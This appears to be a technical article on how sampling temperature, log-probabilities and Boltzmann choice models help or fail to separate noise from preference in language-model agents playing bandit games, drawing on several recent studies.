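# Sampling temperature and token log-probabilities as experimental controls on how randomly language-model agents choose

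## Why noisy choices do not reveal how much an agent cares

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model, reads an action from the model's reply, and carries it out. The reply is randomly sampled, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. Suppose an agent plays two slot machines many thousands of times. One machine pays better, the agent has seen ample evidence of this, and it picks that machine 88% of the time. After an update to the underlying model, the figure drops to 73%, so the agent now picks the worse machine more than twice as often as before. It may have become noisier while its preferences stayed the same. Or its preferences may have changed, and perhaps it now cares less about the winnings or has acquired a liking for the other machine.

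An operator who reduces the randomness will make a noisy agent's choices steadier, but will make an agent with a changed objective pursue that objective more consistently.

Experimenters who study language models have two tools that psychologists who study people lack. They can often set the *sampling temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is, and they can sometimes read the *log-probability* of each piece of text, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Neither tool alone reveals how much an agent cares, for a reason that appears even in the simplest mathematical model of noisy choice.

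### From logits to a sampled token

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and T is the sampling temperature, also called the decoding temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

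Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Decoding temperature T | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At T = 1 the program samples from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the top token, A, whose probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. A higher temperature flattens the distribution towards a third each, but A stays more likely than B, and B more likely than C, at every finite temperature. The log-odds of A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference of their logits divided by T, so they fall from 2 to 1 to 0.5 down the table.

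Only the differences between logits matter in this formula, so adding 5 to all three would leave the table unchanged. Multiplying every logit and the temperature by the same number also changes nothing. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 sampled at T = 2 give exactly the middle row. This second fact is harmless as long as the experimenter knows T, but its counterpart in the theory of choice causes much more trouble.

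### The same formula as a model of choice

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use the softmax for another purpose, to describe an agent that usually picks good options and sometimes errs. An agent is *Boltzmann-rational* if it chooses option *a* with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(R(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(R(b)/\tau)}$$

R(a) is the reward the agent attaches to the option, and τ is its choice temperature, which measures how loosely its choices follow its rewards. A small τ means the agent nearly always takes the best option, and a very large τ means it picks almost at random. Many papers write β for 1/τ and call it the inverse temperature or sometimes, confusingly, just the temperature. When an action has later consequences, its long-run value replaces R(a) in the model.

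The formula is the same as the one for decoding, except that R takes the place of the logits. The experimenter can in principle look up a logit, but R is a hypothesis about what the agent is trying to achieve, and nobody has a direct measurement of it.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces the Boltzmann formula to Luce's 1959 work on choice and to independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that how strongly an agent favours one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. Suppose the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the gap between their rewards, through some increasing function ψ. With three options, the ratio of *a* to *b* times the ratio of *b* to *c* must equal the ratio of *a* to *c*, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂) for any two gaps. Only exponential functions satisfy this, so ψ(d) = exp(d/τ) for some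 positive τ. The derivation does not determine the value of τ.

The derivation needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the reward gap that yields proper probabilities passes the test, so an experimenter using two slot machines has to assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and cannot check it. For larger menus, Pitis suggests adding or removing other actions and checking whether the log-odds between a fixed pair change. They often do when some options are near-copies of one another, which is the best-known way for the rule to fail. The Boltzmann model is still the default across much of machine learning, including in reward models trained on human comparisons of a chatbot's answers, so its limitations affect many applications.

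### Why reward and choice temperature trade off exactly

With two options the rule reduces to

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\tau}\right)}$$

An agent with a reward gap of 2 between its options and a choice temperature of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time. An agent with a gap of 20 and a temperature of 10 does the same, because the exponent in the choice formula is the gap divided by the temperature, which is 2 in both cases. Their choices therefore don't show that the second agent has ten times as much at stake and is ten times as noisy.

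Multiplying both R and τ by any positive number k leaves every choice probability unchanged, because each term in the Boltzmann formula depends on the ratio R(a)/τ, and kR(a)/(kτ) = R(a)/τ. This holds for any number of options and any amount of data.

Under the Boltzmann model, choices do reveal the ratios between reward gaps. If two pairs (R, τ) and (R′, τ′) predict the same probabilities on a menu, they predict the same log-odds between every two options, so R′(a) − R′(b) must equal R(a) − R(b) multiplied by τ′/τ. The two reward functions can then differ only by that positive factor and an added constant, neither of which changes the ratios. An observer who accepts the model can therefore learn, for example, that the step from the worst option to the middle one is twice the step from the middle one to the best. The observer cannot learn the absolute size of either step, because the choices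 supply no unit for measuring it.

When the slot-machine agent's rate of choosing the better machine fell from 88% to 73%, the log-odds in the formula fell from 2 to 1. The choice temperature may have doubled with the reward gap unchanged. Or the agent may have come to care half as much about the difference in winnings, which would halve the reward gap, with the temperature unchanged. It may also have come to care three times as much while its choice temperature rose sixfold. All three explanations are consistent with 73%, and another million plays would give a more precise estimate of the log-odds without favouring any of them. In statistical terms, the data *identify* the ratio of reward gap to choice temperature, meaning that only one value of the ratio fits, but they do not identify the gap or the temperature separately.

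In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out that in two-player zero-sum games, an observer cannot distinguish a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from a highly irrational agent playing for high stakes. Earlier methods for inferring payoffs from players' moves assumed that the choice temperature was known. Virk and colleagues estimate both the payoffs and the temperature, but they must first assume an overall size for the reward parameters. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated temperature is off by the same factor. In one simulation, the true size was 5 and the true temperature was 2, so assuming a size of 1 gave an estimated temperature near 0.4. The method still estimated the relative weights of the payoff features well when the assumed size was ten times too large or too small.

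Pitis applies this point to training language models on human feedback. Such training rewards the model for scoring well on a learned reward and penalizes it for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when training began. The scale of the reward and the size of the penalty affect the result only through their ratio, so a developer who searches over both repeats the same search many times. Any claim about the right temperature is, in Pitis's words, "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on fitting models to individual users' preferences, removes the same ambiguity by requiring the reward weights to sum to one. That convention works well for making predictions, but it does not measure how much the user cares, and neither will any other rule that fixes the scale without evidence from outside the choices.

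### What a known choice temperature buys

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) establishes exactly how much of the reward an observer could recover if they knew τ. The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, each transition gives a reward, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ. The agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, is Boltzmann-rational with respect to how good each action is if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The paper assumes the most favourable case, in which the observer knows the whole policy rather than just a sample of behaviour. It proves that the policy then determines the reward function up to two kinds of change.

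One is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. This lowers the value of every action in a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change how the actions compare. If the episode ends after a single choice, potential shaping adds the same constant to every option's reward.

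The other change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the expected reward the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same policy as rewards of 5 and 5.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes how often a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses the better option. With τ held at 1, doubling the reward gap between two options from 2 to 4 raises that probability from 88% to 98%, and an observer who knows τ can detect the change. A perfectly optimal agent's choices reveal which actions are best but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent errs more often when the margin is small, so the observer can estimate the margin from its errors. Skalse and colleagues similarly observe that when human raters compare two courses of action, comparisons with Boltzmann noise carry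 more information about reward than noiseless ones. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

All of that assumes the observer uses the right τ. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that an observer who fits the Boltzmann model with the wrong τ still infers a reward function that ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. (Both papers use τ for the dynamics of the environment and β for what is here 1/τ.) Two reward functions share such a ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant, so the positive constant is the only further thing the observer loses by using the wrong τ.

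Skalse and Abate treat this as good news, and for many uses it is. An engineer who wants to infer a goal from demonstrations and then compute the best policy for it in the same environment doesn't need the scale. Someone asking whether an agent became noisier or came to care less does need it, because the ranking of policies is the same under both explanations.

Skalse and Abate show that a wrong choice temperature is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is guaranteed to preserve the full ranking. If the agent's choices follow some other rule, the observer may still identify the best actions, provided that the agent takes them most often, but may get the rest of the ranking wrong. A small mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics of the environment can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also recount a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that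 an algorithm that favours the simplest joint explanation of the reward and the rule of behaviour will always have degenerate solutions available when it learns both from a single stream of choices.

### Noise and the search for information

An agent might also leave the better-looking machine to explore, which need not involve sloppiness or a new goal. *Random exploration* is extra noise that makes the agent stray from the option that looks best without aiming at anything in particular. *Directed exploration* is a preference for the option the agent knows least about, because what it learns there may help it choose better later.

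Psychologists use the Horizon Task to separate random exploration from directed exploration. A participant watches or makes four prescribed plays on two slot machines and then gets either one free choice or six. Exploring can help only when there are six. The prescribed plays are split evenly between the machines in some games and three to one in others. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave a text version of this task to GPT-3, an early large language model, and *CogBench* (2024) later used the same scoring rule in a set of psychology tests for language models. The rule scores only the first free choice. It counts as random exploration if it goes to the machine with the lower average after an even split, and as directed exploration if it goes to the less-played machine after an uneven one.

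The rule assumes that the agent wants points. If an agent prefers the machine on the left and always chooses it, and the better machine is equally often on either side, the agent will pick the machine with the lower average in about half of the equal-exposure games. It would then score as a heavy random explorer even though none of its choices were random.

People are harder to predict when they have six choices to come than when they have one. "Noise" in practice means whatever the researcher's model leaves unexplained, so the extra variability could reflect a pattern the model misses. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Exploration is Random*, using Horizon Task data from 1,392 participants and over 1.2 million trials. The standard model, which has only a few parameters, predicted 80.7% of first free choices correctly in the one-choice games and 73.2% in the six-choice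 games. If the extra variability hid a pattern too complicated for that model, a more flexible one should have narrowed the gap. Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network, which fit behaviour much better overall, so part of what the standard model had counted as noise was structure. But the gap hardly narrowed, with networks that were also given the participant's identity averaging 81.9% and 75.9%. A similar gap appeared in each participant's very first game, and it persisted when the networks carried information over from earlier games.

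This is decent evidence that the extra variability is not an artefact of an overly simple model, though the effects of a passing mood, or of anything else missing from the networks' inputs, would still count as noise. But it does not solve the scale problem, because participants with six choices ahead may be choosing more randomly or giving less weight to the points at stake in the first choice. Either would shrink the log-odds and make the choices harder to predict, no matter how flexible the network is.

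### Decoding temperature, sharpness and choice temperature

Studies of language models now estimate the same kind of parameters from the models' choices. For instance, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimates directed and random exploration in language models playing slot-machine games, and finds more directed exploration in models with thinking switched on. Three quantities are easy to confuse in such studies.

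The *decoding temperature* T is a setting. The experimenter chooses it, and it acts on tokens.

*Sharpness* is how far apart the model's logits are before they are divided by T. It comes from the model's training and the prompt. Two models at the same T can differ greatly in how variable their choices are just because one's logits are more widely spaced than the other's.

An analyst estimates the *choice temperature* τ by assuming a reward function and finding the value of τ for which the Boltzmann rule best fits the agent's actions.

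Suppose the slot machines pay 8 and 6 points on average, and the agent names its choice in a single token. One model's logit for the better machine is 4 higher than its logit for the other, and the experimenter samples at T = 2. The log-odds are therefore 2, and the agent picks the better machine 88% of the time. A second model has a logit gap of only 2, but sampling it at T = 1 gives the same 88%. An analyst who sees only the actions and assumes that the agent's reward is the number of points will estimate τ = 1 for both models. If the analyst instead assumes that each point is worth ten units of reward, the estimate will be τ = 10 for both.

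The experimenter in this example knows T and the token probabilities, so unlike the analyst, they can work out how much of the variability came from the temperature setting and how much was already in the logits. But knowing the decoding temperature does not separate reward from the choice temperature τ, because a logit gap of 4 could be a large reward gap divided by a large τ or a small reward gap divided by a small τ.

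## A choice made in one token: two-armed bandits

In a two-armed bandit game, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, such as slot machines, and has to learn their payout rates by trying them. When a language-model agent plays by answering with a single token, X or Y, the probability of each token is the probability of that action, so changing the sampling temperature directly changes the agent's policy.

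As in the earlier three-token example, the log-odds equal the logit gap divided by T. At T = 1 they are just the gap itself, which for a Boltzmann-rational agent equals ΔR/τ, where ΔR is the reward gap between the options. At any other decoding temperature the log-odds are therefore

$$\log\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)}=\frac{\Delta R}{\tau T}$$

Raising T from 1 to 2 has the same effect as doubling the choice temperature, τ. An agent that picks the better machine 88% of the time at T = 1 (log-odds of 2) picks it 73% of the time at T = 2 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. An experimenter can set T to 2 to reproduce the fall from 88% to 73% that the model update caused in the earlier example, then multiply the measured log-odds by T to recover their value at T = 1. That value is ΔR/τ, so it still doesn't separate the reward gap, ΔR, from the choice temperature.

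The rule applies to one prompt at a time, and in a bandit game the prompt changes every turn because it contains the history of play. Suppose that at T = 1 the log-odds are 6 on half of the turns and 0 on the other half. The agent picks the favoured machine about 75% of the time overall. An analyst who converts that average to log-odds and halves the result will predict 63% at T = 2. The correct figure is 73%, because the probability falls only to 95% on the first half of the turns and stays at 50% on the rest.

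### What log-probabilities save

Without log-probabilities, the experimenter must estimate each choice probability by running the same prompt many times. Estimating log-odds of 2 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,700 runs. One reading of the token's log-probability gives the same quantity with no sampling error.

Reading log-probabilities instead of sampling reduces the number of runs needed most when an action is rare. If an action has probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is 0.9999ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 runs. Estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value would take nearly 4 million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in *n*, a sample of *n* almost always contains no instance of it, so sampling cannot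 distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

An experimenter who can set T but cannot read log-probabilities can instead estimate the probability of a rare choice by raising T. In a choice between two tokens, a probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to log-odds of about −9.2. Setting T = 2 halves the log-odds to about −4.6, so the rare token appears about a hundred times in 10,000 runs instead of about once. The experimenter can then double the measured log-odds to estimate their value at T = 1. Doubling them also doubles the error, and the method fails if the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling.

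An experimenter using reported log-probabilities must know which temperature they refer to. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that inference software such as vLLM and the OpenAI API typically computes them from the raw logits, as if T were 1, regardless of the sampling temperature. If so, the experimenter divides the log-odds by T to get the log-odds that governed the choice. If the software has already applied T, no further division is needed.

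Log-probabilities remove only sampling error. They do not separate ΔR from τ, and an exact value for one prompt does not show how much the value varies between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with that variation by using the most extreme probabilities across prompts to forecast how often a behaviour will occur.

### Three models and two planets

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest test discussed here of how decoding settings affect one-token bandit choices. Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to act as a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y on each trial in search of gold coins. Each prompt listed every earlier visit and whether it had yielded coins. They limited the reply to one token, counted anything other than X or Y as invalid, and gave invalid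 replies a reward of zero.

In one version of the game, both planets gave a reward on 25% of visits. In the other, X gave a reward on 75% of visits and Y on 25%. Each model played both versions under four decoding settings: *strict* (temperature 0, top-p 0.5), *moderate* (temperature 1, top-p 0.5), *default-like* (temperature 1, top-p 1) and *exploratory* (temperature 2, top-p 1). Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trials in every condition, for a total of 480,000 choices across all models.

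The models settled on one planet and stayed there, as the results under the strict setting show.

| Strict setting | DeepSeek | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Equal planets: switched after a loss | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Unequal planets: chose the better one | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Unequal planets: switched after a loss | 2% | 10% | 1% |

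When the planets were equal, sticking with one did not reduce the models' rewards, and they collected about 25 per 100 trials, as any player would. Averages over runs hide this behavior. Under the moderate setting, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time overall because roughly half of the runs had settled on X and half on Y. Its share of choices varied between runs with a spread of 0.45, apparently a standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5 here. Independent coin flips would have given a spread of about 0.05.

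Higher temperature weakened the pattern somewhat. With equal planets, the models almost never switched after a win under most settings, but under the exploratory setting DeepSeek switched after 9% of wins and Gemini after 13%.

On the first trial, before seeing any payouts, the models almost always chose X. Wang and colleagues attribute the equal-planet results to an early bias from the order of the options, which occasional wins then reinforced. In the unequal game the better planet was also X, so an agent that always chose X and ignored the coins would have scored perfectly. High scores in that game therefore do not by themselves show that the models were responding to reward. In the equal game, however, about as many runs locked onto Y as onto X, which suggests that outcomes did affect the models' choices.

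Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and that raising the temperature or top-p mainly changes how their behaviour looks while this strategy persists. If "strategy" means the rule that turns a history into logits, the conclusion is true of any model, because temperature is applied after the logits are computed. If it means how deterministically the agent acts, then by the derivation above, doubling T should halve the log-odds for every history. The experiment's settings and its analysis could each have hidden that change.

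### Top-p with only two options

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed *p*, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, and sampling from that set. In open-ended text, the set might contain dozens of words. If two options, X and Y, hold nearly all the probability, the likelier one has more than half of it unless they are tied, so a top-p of 0.5 leaves only that option at any temperature.

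The strict and moderate settings are therefore close to identical. Both are close to *greedy* decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The exceptions are near-ties in which stray tokens hold enough probability to keep the likelier planet below one half. For an agent with log-odds of 2 at T = 1 and no top-p limit, the four settings have these effects on a single choice:

| Setting | Temperature | Top-p | Chance of the likelier option |
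|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Default-like | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Exploratory | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Only the last two rows measure the effect of temperature on a random choice. Similar behaviour under the first two settings is no evidence that the models are insensitive to temperature.

Milder truncation can also distort such experiments. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for top-p and explains that practitioners nearly always combine temperature with some truncation, to avoid sampling the unlikely tokens that a high temperature makes more probable. A top-p of 0.95 removes an option with 2% probability. If T = 2 raises that option to about 12%, the agent can choose it again, and its rate of choosing the favourite falls from 100% to 88%. Someone unaware of the truncation might mistake this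 for a sudden change in the agent, even though the underlying logits are the same.

The temperature an experimenter requests may also differ from the one the model uses. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3 0324*, a copy of the documentation for one DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's interface converts a requested temperature of 1 to 0.3. The formula in *deepseek v3 0324*, another copy, converts a requested 2 to 1.3. If Wang and colleagues used this model through that interface, DeepSeek's default-like setting was also nearly greedy, because log-odds of 2 become 6.7 at a temperature of 0.3.

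### A ceiling on the fitted inverse temperature

To describe the strategy behind the choices, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model. The agent keeps a running value V for each planet and, after a visit that pays *r* (1 for gold, 0 for nothing), updates it by

$$V \leftarrow V + A\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate A says how far one outcome moves the value. The unvisited planet's value stays put, and both start at zero. The agent then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with log-odds equal to the difference in values times an inverse temperature. (Wang and colleagues write τ for the inverse temperature, which is 1/τ in the notation used here.)

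The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperatures were almost all between 4.98 and 5, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

That ceiling of 5 is low for these data. Once an agent has learned the true payout rates of 75% and 25%, its values for the two planets differ by 0.5. An inverse temperature of 5 then gives log-odds of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which means choosing the better planet 92% of the time. The models chose it 95% to 98% of the time under the strict setting, which would take an inverse temperature of about 6 to 8 with the same gap. The gap can be wider if the agent hardly ever visits Y, because Y's value then stays near its starting point of zero. With a gap of 0.75, an inverse temperature of 5 gives almost 98%.

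That explanation does not apply to the equal-planet game. If the agent values its favourite planet at 0.25 and the other at zero, staying after 97% of losses requires an inverse temperature of about 14.

Under greedy decoding, no finite inverse temperature is correct because the agent never picks the option with the lower logit. The strict and moderate settings should therefore push the estimate to the analyst's upper limit, as long as the model's preferences roughly follow the fitted values. Much of the apparent determinism in those settings comes from the decoder.

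The ceiling also weakens the comparison between T = 1 and T = 2. If doubling T halved an agent's inverse temperature from 14 to 7, the estimate would be about 5 both times. A fall from 8 to 4 would appear as a fall from 5 to 4. Estimates that stay near the ceiling are therefore compatible with the halving that the derivation predicts.

Wang and colleagues decided that their result at the ceiling reflected "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". They are probably right that the language models were very consistent, since the low switching rates don't depend on the fitted model. But the level of consistency is unknown above 5, so the result cannot show that temperature left it unchanged. They are more cautious at the end of the paper, where they suggest that a fitted model that includes a habit of repeating past choices, or a separate allowance for formatting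 errors, might reveal whether the ceiling is genuine or a sign that they fitted the wrong model.

Their follow-up gives some support to the second possibility. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three newer models play a 250-trial game at temperature 1 and top-p 1, in which the better planet changed without warning. The analysis coded outcomes as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which doubles the gap between good and bad options, so an inverse temperature of 2.5 there is roughly equivalent to 5 in the first study. Under the simpler of two learning models, the estimates for the language models ranged from 3.3 to 8.5, all above 2.5. The models and the game were different, so these figures cannot replace the capped ones, but they suggest that a ceiling of 5 is restrictive.

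In the second learning model, an outcome on the chosen planet also moves the value of the other planet in the opposite direction. All the inverse temperatures fell under this model, although the choices were the same. When the changes followed a random order, the estimate dropped from 7.5 to 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 8.5 to 5.6 for Gemini-3. Each win in the second model moves the two values further apart, so a smaller multiplier produces the same log-odds. This is another form of the trade-off between reward scale and choice temperature. Wang, Ward and Zhang now warn that inverse temperature absorbs any source of consistent choices that the learning model leaves out. They recommend treating claims about determinism as claims about a class of models.

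### Gemini at temperature 2

In one condition of the first study, temperature clearly changed behaviour. With unequal planets, Gemini earned 74.22 rewards per 100 trials under the strict setting and 50.06 under the exploratory one. It chose the better planet 98% of the time under the strict setting but 65% under the exploratory one, and its fitted inverse temperature fell to about 0.93. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in rewards to invalid outputs, which they put at around 2%.

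High temperatures produce invalid outputs, and the increase can be abrupt. Suppose the logits are 24 for X, 22 for Y and 0 for each of 100,000 other tokens. The other tokens have a combined probability of about 3 in a million at T = 1 and 31% at T = 2. At T = 2, X gets 73% of the valid answers, as the one-token rule predicts, because the other tokens do not affect the ratio of X to Y. (This ignores the possibility that some of the other tokens are alternative spellings of X or Y.) An experimenter can separate invalid outputs from changes in choice by reporting the share of invalid answers and then computing choice rates among the valid ones. Limiting the number of candidate tokens, a setting Wang and colleagues left at each provider's default, can also keep the invalid share down.

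But invalid answers, at 2% of trials, are too rare to explain Gemini's missing rewards. An agent that chooses the better planet 65% of the time should earn 0.65 × 75 + 0.35 × 25 = 57.5 rewards. The same calculation is accurate under the strict setting, where a rate of 98% predicts 74 rewards and Gemini earned 74.22. So choosing the worse planet more often accounts for about 17 of the 24 lost rewards. The invalid answers could account for at most another 1.5, if every one replaced a visit to the better planet. That leaves about 6 rewards unexplained, far more than chance would produce over 20,000 trials.

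Invalid answers would have to make up about 13% of trials to explain the gap if the 65% refers to valid answers only, or about 30% if it refers to all trials. Perhaps the 2% is an average over several conditions, most with hardly any invalid answers. Wang and colleagues put the rates for each condition in a public repository, and those rates could settle the question.

The remaining 65% is not obviously a new strategy either. Gemini's response to losses under this setting looks much like noise, rather than learning from failure. It switched planets after 51% of losses, against 1% under the strict setting, but an agent that ignored its history and picked X with probability 0.65 on every trial would switch after 54% of losses and 40% of wins. Such an agent would switch more often after losses only because most losses happen on Y, and its next pick is usually X. Gemini switched after 32% of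 wins, so it repeated successful choices a little more often than such an agent would.

Doubling T may not fully explain the drop in Gemini's inverse temperature, however. The default-like setting differs from the exploratory one only in temperature, and Gemini's inverse temperature there was at the ceiling, so the fall to 0.93 is more than fivefold. The one-token rule predicts a halving for a fixed history. The larger fall may be partly due to changes in the histories. A model that has mostly chosen X gets a prompt full of visits to X, which may widen the logit gap in favour of X. At T = 2 the record is more mixed, so the gap may be smaller even before the decoder divides it by T. The invalid answers and the shortcomings of the learning model could also contribute.

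### When noise changes what the agent learns

Because of this feedback through the history, a higher temperature can even improve an agent's choices. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1 8B press one of five coloured buttons 500 times. One button gave a reward on 60% of presses and the others on 40%. The model answered with a short fixed sentence in which only the colour varied, so this was close to a one-token choice, though stray tokens elsewhere in the sentence could make the answer invalid.

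| Decoding temperature | Presses on the best button | Runs that never pressed it in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 13% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 67.5% | 0% |

At temperature 0, the figures are consistent with 2 of the 20 runs settling on the best button and the other 18 on a worse one. At 1.5, the model tried enough buttons to find the best one, although Gurjar and colleagues also saw more invalid actions above a temperature of 1. The increase from temperature 0 to 1.5 is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because each setting had only 20 runs of one small model.

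For any single prompt, raising T always makes the model's most probable button less likely. This result is consistent with that, because randomness in the early choices gave the model different evidence, and its most probable button was then more often the right one. Other experiments have found less effect over a whole game. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, for instance, found no systematic shift in fitted exploration strategies between low, default and high temperatures.

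An experimenter with access to log-probabilities can separate temperature's direct effect on each choice from its indirect effect through the game's history. They would save the histories from games played at T = 1 and T = 2, give both sets to the model again, and read the log-odds of the options at T = 1. Because every reading is taken at the same temperature, any difference between the sets comes from what the agent had seen and done. The direct effect of T is to divide these log-odds by T.

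## Turning the temperature up in gambles and insurance claims

In a slot-machine game, an analyst can assume that the agent wants coins and can work out what each machine is worth. But when a language model reads four insurance claims and picks one to send to an investigator, the analyst doesn't know in advance how suspicious the model finds each claim or how much it values picking the right one. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) estimates these beliefs and values from the model's choices, along with a sensitivity α that measures how closely the choices follow them. Helzner then raises the decoding temperature to see whether α falls.

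As the temperature rose, the fitted sensitivity fell for GPT-4o, though by much less than the one-token rule predicts, and showed no clear decline for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and Helzner presents the experiment as an illustration of his method, so the results are mainly evidence about whether a fitted sensitivity can measure how randomly an agent chooses.

### From a written assessment to a choice

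The *subjective expected utility* of an option is the average value to the agent of its possible consequences, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Helzner's choice model constructs it from text.

The language model first considers each option in isolation and writes a short assessment of it. An embedding model then converts each assessment into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A standard compression method reduces each list to 32 numbers, written *w*ᵣ for option *r*.

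The choice model turns those numbers into beliefs about consequences. An insurance claim has three: neither, one or both of two investigators agree that it deserves investigation. A table of weights, β, converts *w*ᵣ into a score for each consequence, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities ψ. Each consequence *k* also has a utility *v*ₖ, which is the same for every claim. The worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The expected utility η of an option, and the probability that the agent chooses it, are then

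$$\eta_r=\sum_k \psi_{r,k}\,v_k \qquad\qquad P(r)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\,\eta_r)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha\,\eta_j)}$$

Suppose the middle consequence has a utility of 0.6. A claim with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for the three consequences has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.68. A second claim, with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 55%, has an expected utility of 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.55 = 0.64. If α is 50, the log-odds of picking the first claim are 50 × 0.04 = 2, so the agent picks it 88% of the time.

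The second formula is the Boltzmann rule with α in place of 1/τ, so a higher α means less random choices.

Helzner estimates β, the utilities and α together by Bayesian methods. He starts with a prior distribution over the possible values of each, representing how plausible they are before he sees any data, and updates these distributions using the choices. The result for α is a median and a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing α if the model and the priors are right.

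### Why the utilities run from 0 to 1

Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and dividing α by the same constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices can't determine α unless the scale of the utilities is fixed. If the worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, α is the log-odds that the agent would choose the best consequence over the worst when both are certain.

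In terms of R and τ, α is the reward gap between the best and worst consequences, divided by τ. The convention makes α measurable by including the stakes in it. This matters little in this experiment, because the same language model makes the choices at every decoding temperature.

Helzner proves that if the expected utilities are known, choices from any menu where those utilities are not all equal are enough to determine α. But the analyst has to estimate the expected utilities from the same choices, which determine only the products α(ηᵣ − ηₛ). For example, if the log-odds between the most and least attractive claims are 4, α could be 40 with expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, or 400 with expected utilities of 0.51 and 0.50.

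A restrictive theory of the agent's beliefs could rule out most of these combinations, but Helzner confirms that the weights β can produce any pattern of beliefs across the options, because there are only 30 options and each is described by 32 numbers. Choices among 30 options give at most 29 independent differences in log-odds, one too few to determine both α and the 29 differences in expected utility. On their own, the choices give only a lower bound on α.

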